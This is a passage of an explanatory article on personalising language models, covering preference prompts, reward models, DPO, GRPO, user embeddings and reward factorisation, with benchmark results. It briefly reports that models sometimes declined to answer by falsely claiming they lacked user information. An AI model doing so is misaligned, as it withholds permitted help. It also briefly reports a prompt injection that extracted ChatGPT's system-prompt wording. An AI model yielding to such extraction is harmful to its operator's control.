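# Combining preference prompts with reinforcement learning from preference feedback to personalise language models

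## How prompts and preference feedback each shape a model's answers

Personalising a language model means fitting its answers to the person asking. One broad approach is to describe the user's preferences in the prompt, and the other is to train the model on records of which answers people chose over others. Some methods do both, though it is not obvious in advance that either approach adds much to the other.

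*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these training methods, gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark room. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for daily habits and a note about seeing a clinician. Neither is wrong, but suppose a user named Mina is asking on her phone at two in the morning. She wants the short kind of answer, and the model gives the long kind by default.

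Mina can add a line asking the model to answer in one or two plain sentences, without headings or lists. This line is a preference prompt, which is text given to a model to describe what a user wants from its answers. A chat program joins any standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new question into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model then generates a continuation of that sequence. Including Mina's line makes short continuations more likely but doesn't change the model itself, so the long answer comes back if she deletes the line.

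A user doesn't have to write her preferences into the prompt herself. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form in which one step selects relevant material from the information a system holds about a user (documents, fixed attributes, past interactions, preferences) and another combines it with the question. The term "user signals" covers this stored information. A preference summary is a short text about the user's preferences that a model writes from those signals.

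The other route is preference feedback. Mina looks at pairs of answers to many different questions and picks the one she likes better each time. Training on enough of her picks changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that short answers become likely without any instruction in the input. She never has to say that she cares about length, and she may not know that she does. Much of the original reason for training on comparisons is that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. However, everyone who uses the model shares its weights, and Mina's picks are only a few of the many used to train it.

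Prompting and training on preference feedback also depend on each other. A model fresh from pretraining, which teaches it only to predict the next token of existing text, follows instructions poorly. Lambert notes that if it is given a question about the capital of France, it might go on to ask about the capital of Germany. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models made them follow explicit constraints more reliably. So "prompting alone" nearly always means prompting a model that other people's preference feedback has already shaped. The dispute is over the value of further training aimed at differences between users.

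### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues set out the pipeline that later work treats as standard. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. In the first step, the labellers wrote examples of good answers and the model learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labellers ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave a set of pairwise comparisons, six for four answers, and a second model learned from these to score answers. The third step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The first model wrote answers and the second scored them.

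That second model is the reward model. Its job is to turn a pile of "this one, not that one" into a number for any answer, including answers that nobody has compared. The link between the two is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88%, and three about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a question changes none of the probabilities. A score of 4 on the sleep question therefore need not mean the same thing as a score of 4 on a tax question.

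To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number from the model's internal state at the last token. For each comparison in the data they compute a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher instead, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones wherever the current scores disagree with the labels.

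The policy is the language model that writes the answers, and the last step trains it to earn high scores. Left to itself it would go too far. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for holding it back: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

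maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ a frozen copy of the model as it was before this step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given prompt it is the average, over answers the policy writes, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how much drift costs. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, write 1/β in its place, so that a large β means a looser leash.)

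The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which is worth having because it shows what the training does to Mina's question:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are just two answers, the starting model gives the short one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores it two points higher. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the short answer about 65% of the time. With β at 0.5 it does so 93% of the time, and with β at 5 only 27%. Training therefore reweights the starting model's answer probabilities by an amount that depends on the reward and on β, which sets the penalty for drifting from that model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models for personalisation, sets this penalty to zero in its reinforcement-learning runs.

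Computing the ideal policy directly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer, so practitioners approximate it in small steps. Three algorithms for doing this appear often in the personalisation literature.

Ouyang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In PPO, the policy writes answers and another network, the value model, predicts their rewards. PPO then makes answers that earn more than predicted more likely and the others less likely. It limits how much a single update can gain from changing any probability, which keeps training stable.

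*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or having the policy write answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β times the log of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. The loss for a comparison therefore depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the two answers.

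DPO trains on preferences without a reinforcement-learning loop. Papers often classify it as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) anyway, arguably with good reason, since it aims at the same objective and, as Lambert stresses, still fits an implicit reward. But the label obscures a practical difference, which is that PPO and GRPO learn from answers the current policy has just written, whereas basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs that may have come from other models. Here, "preference-based training" refers to the whole family, and "reinforcement learning" refers only to methods with the loop.

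### One score for everyone

The reward model r(x, y) takes only a question x and an answer y, so it returns the same score whoever is asking.

Suppose Mina always picks the short answer to the sleep question and another user, Tom, always picks the long one. Training raises the short answer's score relative to the long one's on her comparisons and lowers it on his. The loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, even though each user's choice is entirely predictable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same problem with a user who likes formal answers and one who likes casual ones, where the shared model scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

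The problem remains when the two groups differ in size. If 70% of users are like Mina and 30% like Tom, the best fit scores the short answer about 0.85 points higher, which the formula converts into a 70% probability. The model then ranks the short answer first for everyone, including the users like Tom who prefer the other one. More comparisons in the same proportions would only make the 0.85 estimate more precise. The exception is a question whose wording gives some indication of which kind of user is asking.

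Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared truth. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Carelessness and hard cases must account for some of the disagreement, but only one person labelled most comparisons, so the data do not show whether a given choice reflects a mistake or a difference in taste. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a choice but is missing from the model's input, and proves that training on the pooled choices amounts to a form of voting.

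A shared reward can also work against a preference prompt. In the formula for the ideal policy, Mina's line of text changes the first factor, the starting model's probabilities, and preference feedback supplies the second. Suppose her line raises the chance of a short answer to 90%, but the reward model reflects a crowd that prefers long answers and scores them two points higher regardless of her line. Training with β at 1 then lowers the chance of a short answer to about 55%. These figures are invented, but the same mechanism applies whenever the reward doesn't depend on the prompt, because the policy can then earn a higher reward by going against the prompt.

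Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, a method for writing preference summaries, reject the obvious solution of training a model for each user as computationally infeasible. A single user also rarely supplies enough comparisons to train one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of granularity. Fitting a model to each individual is the finest level and needs the most data per person. Fitting it to types of people, or personas, needs less data but loses more of the differences between individuals. The standard pipeline fits the model to the general public.

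Most personalised methods keep one shared model and give it an additional input. In the notation of *PerSPL* (2026), a personalised reward model computes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user. The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss stay the same. Mina's and Tom's comparisons no longer conflict, because they now concern different inputs. The u can be a user embedding, which is a learned list of numbers that represents one user inside the model. It can also be text, which combines prompting with preference feedback. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested something similar for groups in 2022, with models that developers condition on a group's preferences or that people can easily prompt or fine-tune to represent a group.

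### Where preference text can enter

The simplest place to put a user's preference is the policy's prompt. Mina's line goes before her question, and the policy writes its answer accordingly. A developer may leave the policy's weights unchanged or train it on comparisons in which the chosen answer is the one that fits the stated preference. This training teaches the policy to follow stated preferences in general rather than to favour any particular one, so the prompt still has to supply Mina's.

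Preference text can instead go to the reward model. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a language model condenses a user's history into a short persona description, and a Bradley–Terry reward model takes that description as an input when it scores the chosen and rejected answers. A version trained without the persona serves as the control. Such a reward model is useful even if the policy receives no information about the user. The policy writes, say, sixteen answers, and the system shows Mina the one that scores highest for her, a method called best-of-N sampling. This takes extra computation for every question and can only choose among the answers the policy wrote. Training a shared policy against the reward model does not avoid these limits. Without information about the user, the policy must give Mina and Tom the same mixture of answers, so it again ends up maximising an average over users,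 however finely the reward model distinguishes between them.

In the third arrangement, both the reward model and the policy receive the user's preference information, as in the policy experiments in *P-GenRM* (2026). The reward model takes in a user's past choices, rates how well each new answer fits them, and supplies the scores for GRPO or the pairs for DPO. When the trained policy is tested, its prompt also contains the user's past preferences. These are given as a record of choices rather than a written description, so prompts and feedback can overlap, with the same comparisons used as training data or included in the prompt.

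In the remaining arrangement, a model is trained to write the preference text itself. Chen and colleagues use one language model to infer what a user likes and another to write an answer that fits. The first model turns the user signals into a preference summary, and the second receives no other information about the user. To train the first model, they sample several summaries for the same user and reward each one according to how well it helps the second model distinguish that user's chosen answers from the rejected ones. The reward is a DPO loss with its sign reversed, and GRPO updates the model, so the system combines two of the algorithms described above. Unlike a user embedding, the summary is in ordinary language, so other models can use it without retraining, including commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access.

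These arrangements require different things from the user and can fail in different ways. The policy may ignore text in its prompt. A reward model that has learned to score general quality may give little weight to the user description in its prompt. A summary learned in training may help a model rank answers but still describe the user inaccurately.

### How researchers keep score

Win rate, a common measure, is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's answer to another's, with 50% meaning no difference. It depends heavily on which method is used for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues' largest model won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3, but 71% when the same GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. To show that training adds something beyond prompting, a study therefore needs to compare the trained model with a well-prompted one.

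Preference feedback also depends on who or what judges the answers. The judge may be the user, a hired labeller, or a language model told what to look for. Lambert warns that language-model judges tend to favour long answers and answers resembling their own. A judge that favours length would be a poor choice for Mina, who wants one sentence. The preferences may also come from a simulated user, which is a language model, a rule or a set of reward models that chooses between answers in place of a person.

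Preference accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which a model ranks the user's chosen answer higher. Guessing scores 50%. The measure works for reward models and, through their implicit reward, for DPO-trained policies. It needs only recorded choices, with no new answers or judge. But it checks only the order within each pair. *PerSPL* points out that adding the same amount to all of a user's scores on one question leaves accuracy unchanged, so a reward model can reach perfect accuracy even if its scores for different questions are not comparable. A model that ranks answers well also may not write good ones. Halpern and colleagues write in their survey that a reward model matters only through the policy optimised against it, and that a sound reward model need not yield a sound policy. Higher preference accuracy is evidence that a model predicts Mina's choices better,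 but win rate is closer to measuring whether she gets better answers.

There are three views on how to use preference prompts and feedback. Some hold that a capable model with a good preference prompt is enough, and that training for individual taste adds too little to justify the effort. Others favour relying on people's choices, because people describe their own tastes badly and what they pick is better evidence than what they say. Advocates of combining the two argue that words and choices carry different information, though they disagree about whether to train the policy, the reward model or the text. Experiments can test whether a combination beats a well-prompted model, whether the preferences in a model's input actually change its output, and whether gains with simulated users hold up with real ones. They can't fully settle how far a model should go along with one person's preferences,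 because that is partly a question of values.

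## The case for prompting alone

Mina's one-line prompt illustrates the case for prompting alone. It takes effect on the next answer and requires no history of her choices. Nobody has to train a model for her or store more than a few dozen characters. If the answers come out too short, she can read the line, see why and change it, which she could not do with a user embedding or adjusted weights.

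When a developer releases a better model, a user's preference prompt can be reused unchanged and benefits from whatever the new model does better, whereas a developer who has trained a policy on individual tastes must train it again. Evidence against prompting also goes out of date as models improve. Prompting performed weakly in a 2023 human evaluation, for example, but models have improved a great deal since, and strong models gain more than small ones from a user's raw history.

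Prompting alone is enough only if text can express what a system learns about a person over time and models follow that text.

### How ChatGPT puts preferences into text

ChatGPT's custom instructions are the simplest commercial version of a preference prompt. The user writes them once in the settings, and they apply to every chat. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends them for stable preferences such as output format or a concise, formal or friendly tone, so a user can adjust the chatbot's personality by adding a line of text.

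When ChatGPT's Custom Instructions feature launched in 2023, a developer known as swyx extracted the wording around the instructions. Willison reported in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* that ChatGPT placed the user's profile in the system prompt with a warning that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests. So even at launch, OpenAI was trying to stop the model from overusing the profile.

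Memory is text that the system writes for the user. The first version, from April 2024, kept a list of short notes, mostly made when the user asked for one. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful, and in 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process. In an example from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the redesign, the system notes that a user is going to Singapore in July and later updates the note to say the trip has happened. The resulting text mixes a preference summary, in the sense used here, with facts about the user's life. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources for memory can include past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and ChatGPT draws on them only when they are likely to improve a response.

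In OpenAI's own tests, adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% with ChatGPT's 2025 memory system to 71.3% with the 2026 one, and factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. A typical test checks whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian dishes. The 2026 system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

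The redesign also weakens one of the main arguments for prompting, which is that users can read and edit the text. Mina can open the memory summary, correct it, or mark an item so that ChatGPT brings it up less. But OpenAI warns that the summary omits details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. To remove a fact completely, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that repeats it. One customer in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had used the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the change "really disruptive". Users can switch back to the list where the option is available.

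OpenAI also uses information from users' custom instructions to improve its models, unless they opt out. This includes teaching the models to adapt to instructions, in OpenAI's words, "without overdoing it". Some of a good preference prompt's success therefore comes from training on how people use such prompts.

### Feedback that rewrites the text

A preference prompt that Mina wrote in January doesn't change when something annoys her in June. One way to fix this without changing the model's weights is to use her feedback to edit the prompt. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a system of this kind for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks.

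Suppose a user named Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent first searches its memory, a store of short notes about her. If it finds nothing relevant, it asks her one question and saves the answer. It then acts on the request with the relevant notes in its prompt. If it brings the wrong drink, Kate corrects it, perhaps by explaining that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. A language model then checks whether the correction contains anything personal, condenses it to a note, and either merges it with the most similar existing note or adds a new one. Because Kate makes corrections in words, each one can give the agent more information than a choice between two answers would.

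Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how many mistakes such an agent should make:

expected mistakes = O(K + γ × T / m^k)

T is the number of requests, K the number of times the user's preferences change, and γ the share of requests that are ambiguous. The agent may ask k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has m equally likely answers. The O means "up to a constant factor". With 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, three preference changes, and one question with four possible answers per ambiguous request, the expression in brackets is 3 + 200/4, or 53. A second question reduces it to about 16. An agent that never receives corrections has no such limit, because it keeps acting confidently on an outdated note after a preference changes.

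The bound assumes that one correction repairs everything a change has broken. Real changes may be less simple, as the simulated changes in the experiments were. Forty simulated users gave instructions to a text-only household robot, and twenty simulated shoppers asked for one of three products, or none if all three had a disqualifying feature. GPT-4o ran the agent and played the users, while fixed rules judged the purchases. The agent first learned from feedback, then took a test without feedback. The researchers next changed the users' preferences, often to the opposite, and repeated both stages. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each version of the agent got right.

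| Version of the agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Corrections produced most of the improvement. Adding questions to them raised scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Questions helped more during the learning stage, when they spared users some early mistakes. On the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because it already had a note for everything and stopped asking. The same agent improved after the change in the shopping tests, so the harm from stale notes evidently depends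 on the task.

Liang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the agent and left the memory system unchanged. PAHF's household scores rose to 82.3% and 78.8%, which is the improvement that defenders of prompting promise from upgrading the model alone. Its shopping scores fell slightly, to 38.3% and 67.4%.

These experiments are good evidence that feedback can work through text alone, but they don't show whether training would add anything, because they compared the agent only with cut-down versions of itself and not with a trained policy. The simulated users were also unusually helpful. They named the exact feature that was wrong with a purchase, whereas a real shopper might just close the window. PAHF also has no method for handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

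### How well models keep to what they are told

Remembering a user's preferences helps only if the model acts on them. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested whether models do so with PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question whose obvious answer would violate it. For example, a user who has mentioned disliking jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: a direct statement, a choice among options, and a passing remark in a conversation about something else. The researchers separated the preference from the question with unrelated exchanges from real chats. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check of 200 judgements found errors in 5%.

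The next table shows what percentage of answers to questions about restaurants respected a directly stated preference. In the "reminder" columns, one added sentence told the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

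All three models date from 2024, so their scores are now less interesting than the effect of the reminder. After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro found and applied the preference nine times out of ten with the reminder, but almost never without it. After 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens), the reminder no longer helped Gemini, while o1-preview, which reasons before answering, still scored 98%. For most of the other models, the best method was to retrieve the most relevant earlier exchanges and add them to the prompt, which is roughly how a product's memory feature works.

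Without reminders or similar prompts, the models mostly gave generic answers that ignored the user's preference. These prompts reduced that error but led to others. Models invented preferences, acknowledged the right one and then violated it, or declined to answer, claiming they lacked information about the user. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on answers it had written with a reminder. On new topics, the trained model followed preferences better without a reminder than the original model did with retrieval, which is evidence for training.

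PrefEval's preferences stay fixed and relate closely to the final question, which is less true of the PersonaMem benchmarks. The first, from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), follows 20 invented people whose tastes change with events in their lives. The second, from *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 invented people who rarely state a preference. For example, someone might ask for help with an email that happens to mention what they eat. The model later has to pick which of four reasonable replies suits that person. GPT-5-Chat picked correctly 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

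Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations brought no significant improvement, so length was not the main obstacle. The models with the strongest reasoning did best. Across all the models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user and 33.0% for those that went against one, so the models were partly guessing from the kind of person they took the user to be. Accuracy was lowest, at 17.5%, when the preference in the conversation belonged to somebody else. A much smaller model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning to keep a short written memory reached 55.2%, though on questions from the same source as its training data.

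In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They started from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions, resampled into 200 users, and had GPT-5.5 write the chats, posts and messages around them. Claude Opus 4.8, using tools to search the records, achieved the best overall score, 53.7%. That average includes tasks well outside preference-following, such as summarising messages, so the scores on individual tasks are more informative.

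Models did fairly well when users had said what they wanted. In one task, a user tells the feed to show more or less of a topic, and the ranking is scored on whether it still follows that instruction up to a week later. All the set-ups scored between 72.6 and 77.5 out of 100. When systems had to infer users' motives and recommend posts based on them, scores ranged from 5.8 to 24.2. GPT-5.5 with a short text memory scored 79.7 on tracking changed preferences. Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, but together they suggest that stronger models have become much better at retaining a stated preference over a long history, but have improved much less at working out an unstated one.

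GPT-5.5 also scored higher on personalised chat answers with the short memory than with the full history (57.7 against 46.6), using about 3,600 tokens of input per question instead of 294,000. This supports the claim that prompting takes little compute, at least once the memory exists. But the short memory lost detail, and the score on requests to find a half-remembered post fell from 48.8 to 6.2.

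It remains hard to test fairly how models handle changing preferences, because a model that gives an outdated answer may have forgotten the conversation or remembered it and drawn the wrong conclusion. *HorizonBench* (2026) separates these two failures. Over six months of conversation, its simulated users mention a life event but never state how it changed their preference, and the old preference is always among the answer options. The benchmark bases its rate of preference change on 83,024 ratings that 160 real people gave over 13 weeks.

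Better memory can also make a model use what it remembers too often. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. When a text memory replaced the full history, GPT-5.5's score for leaving personal details out of answers to general questions fell from 85.2 to 77.9, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 75.1 to 78.0. On questions where a sensitive event in the user's life might slip into the answer, Gemini's score rose from 38.0 to 60.2 and GPT-5.5's hardly changed. A developer who moves a user's text memory to a new model therefore can't assume it will have the same effect.

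## The case for learning from a user's choices alone

A text memory holds only what the user, or a model summarising the user's chats, has put into words. Much of what people like in an answer is never put into words. Mina may ask for short answers and still pick the longer one whenever the short one sounds curt, without noticing that she does it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one answer to another, and may not know some of their criteria. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, similarly argue that choosing between two outputs comes more naturally to people than putting numbers on how much each quality should count.

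If that is right, choices should sometimes beat even a careful description. This happened in one test of P-RLHF, a method that learns from both choices and descriptions, where a model trained on choices beat one given the true preference in words. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports another comparison, using PRISM, a dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries who also wrote their own system prompts. Answers written under a user's own prompt won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalised answers. The paper's method, PReF, won 76.7% after five choices from the user and 80.2% after ten.

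The judges in that test were language models role-playing the users from their profiles, and PReF had learned from tens of thousands of judgements made the same way. An ordinary reward model, shared by all users and trained on those judgements, trailed PReF by only around 10%, which would also put it ahead of the users' own prompts. So a good part of PReF's lead over prompting probably came from learning what the judges liked in general rather than what individual users liked.

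### Inferring a user embedding

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, VPL, that turns a handful of a user's comparisons into a user embedding. A language model first converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. A small encoder network combines the numbers for the two answers in each comparison, then merges the results across all of the user's comparisons. The encoder outputs a bell-shaped distribution over possible embeddings, with a mean and a spread for each number in the embedding, so it can represent uncertainty about the user. The reward model takes a question x, a new answer y and an embedding z drawn from this distribution, and returns a score r(x, y, z).

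Training fits the encoder and the reward model together, using this loss for each comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + c × KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with z as an extra input. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p is a standard bell curve centred on zero, the same for everyone. The number c sets how strongly the loss penalises q for differing from p. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users and keeps the embeddings close together, in a region from which a developer can sample new ones.

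That helps when training a policy, which trains on embeddings drawn at random from p, using the rewards that go with each, so it learns to serve a range of possible users. When Mina arrives, the system infers her z from her choices and passes it to the policy, which needs no further training. However, comparisons carry little information about how large a score should be. Poddar and colleagues found that scores for different embeddings came out on very different scales, which disrupts the training of a single policy. They replaced each score with the estimated probability of beating other options in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

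The language experiments with VPL used simulated users. One always chose the more helpful of two answers and another the more honest, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two agreed. A shared reward model built on Llama 2 7B predicted 47.2% of choices correctly, about as well as guessing, while VPL predicted 76.4%. The gap was narrower with four kinds of user and the much smaller GPT-2, where the shared model scored 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. Each user had answered between two and eight survey questions. VPL still beat the shared model when the researchers reversed a quarter of those answers, and matched it when they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user.

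Removing the pairs on which users agree makes a shared model look as bad as possible. The language experiments also measured only how accurately the models predicted preferences. Poddar and colleagues trained policies only in simulated control tasks, such as a robot learning where a particular user wants a bowl.

Training may also produce an embedding that contains nothing about the user, because a reward model can predict many choices from the answers alone and the penalty is smallest when every user has the same distribution. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure, known as posterior collapse, in VPL. When they reversed all of a user's choices to describe someone with the opposite tastes, the embedding in a collapsed model hardly changed.

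With four types of simulated user, VPL collapsed at every penalty setting Kim and Kim tried. Its accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B was 57.1%, against 57.4% for a shared model. Their fix raised accuracy to 62.2%, partly by training the encoder to flip the sign of the embedding's mean when the user's choices flip. With two types of user and the same penalty, VPL didn't collapse but was barely more accurate than the shared model (62.7% against 62.6%), so an embedding can differ from user to user without improving predictions.

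### A weighted sum of shared rewards

Reward factorisation starts from a stronger assumption, which is that people judge answers by the same few criteria and differ only in how much each one matters to them. The reward for user u is then a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_u,k × φ_k(x, y)

Each φ_k is a base reward, a score for one criterion that is the same for every user. The weight w_u,k is how much user u cares about that criterion, and is negative if she dislikes it. Once the base rewards exist, fitting a new user means estimating a few weights rather than training a model.

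Suppose there are two base rewards, φ₁, which is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, and φ₂, which is 1 for a chatty answer and 0 for a plain one. Mina sees four pairs of plain answers, one short and one long, and picks the short one three times. The scores in each pair differ by w₁, so the best fit has sigmoid(w₁) = 3/4 and w₁ = 1.10. She then sees four pairs that set a short, chatty answer against a long, plain one, and picks each kind twice. These scores differ by w₁ + w₂, which must be zero to give a probability of one half, so w₂ = −1.10.

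Mina dislikes chattiness about as much as she likes brevity, though she was never asked about either. The weights also predict her choices between kinds of answer she has never compared. For example, a short, plain answer should beat a long, chatty one by 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20 points, so she should choose it 90% of the time.

Estimates from only eight choices can be absurd. If Mina had picked the short answer all four times in the first set, the best-fitting w₁ would have been infinite. PReF therefore adds a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of half the squared weight, the same four choices would give a w₁ of about 1.04 and a 74% predicted probability of picking the short answer, instead of 100%.

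PReF learns the criteria from users' choices, so nobody has to name them. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, with each entry recording which answer that user chose. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds a few patterns that together reproduce most of the table. Training then refines the users' weights along with a neural network that computes the base rewards for new answers. On the PRISM data, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement.

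PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each choice, it looks for the pair of answers for which the user's preference is most uncertain, given the weights that are still plausible. Once Mina's taste for brevity is clear, asking her to choose between another short and long answer would add little. Fifteen questions selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. To produce an answer, the system either picks the highest-scoring of several candidates or steers the text towards a high score as the model writes it, so it doesn't need to train a separate policy for each user.

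Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "informal". After five choices per user, PReF won 77% of comparisons with the unpersonalised model and VPL won 78%. After 20 choices, PReF had reached 85%, while VPL had levelled off at 80%. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 of them to reach its full accuracy.

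Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, independently arrived at the same formula and call the base rewards "reward features". Their simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both are 2024 models, and few real people choose answers by the number of adverbs. Still, the test shows that a model that only reads someone's choices can miss a pattern in them.

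In a second comparison, Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained on pooled choices without regard to who made them, and refitted only its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original. Its internal features had evidently lost what distinguished one user from another, so the training data for such a system must record who made each choice.

### The test against default GPT-4o

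Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in technical fields. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF estimated the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices (ten, according to the paper's summary). Each of the last 15 pairs contained one answer personalised with those weights and GPT-4o's default answer. Volunteers chose the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

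PReF's results with volunteers are good evidence that fifteen choices can improve on a default answer for real people, even when the base rewards come entirely from simulated users. They don't show that choices work better than preference prompts, because no volunteer wrote one. To produce the personalised answers, GPT-4o revised its default answer many times, each time following an instruction that named random traits, and PReF selected the revision that scored highest for the volunteer. Someone who could name the two traits she wanted might have got much the same answer by typing them.

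The default answer was also a single first draft, while the personalised answer was chosen from a large pool of second drafts. Some of the 67% may reflect this revision and selection rather than personalisation. Choosing from the same pool with another volunteer's weights would have shown how much was due to the individual. Volunteers also varied widely around the average, with some preferring the personalised answer almost every time and others close to indifferent.

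### How many users, and how different

The base rewards have to come from somebody's choices, and two theoretical results concern whose. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population. When there are many raters, the bound is approximately

gap ≤ √(2g × (V_within / n + V_between) / m)

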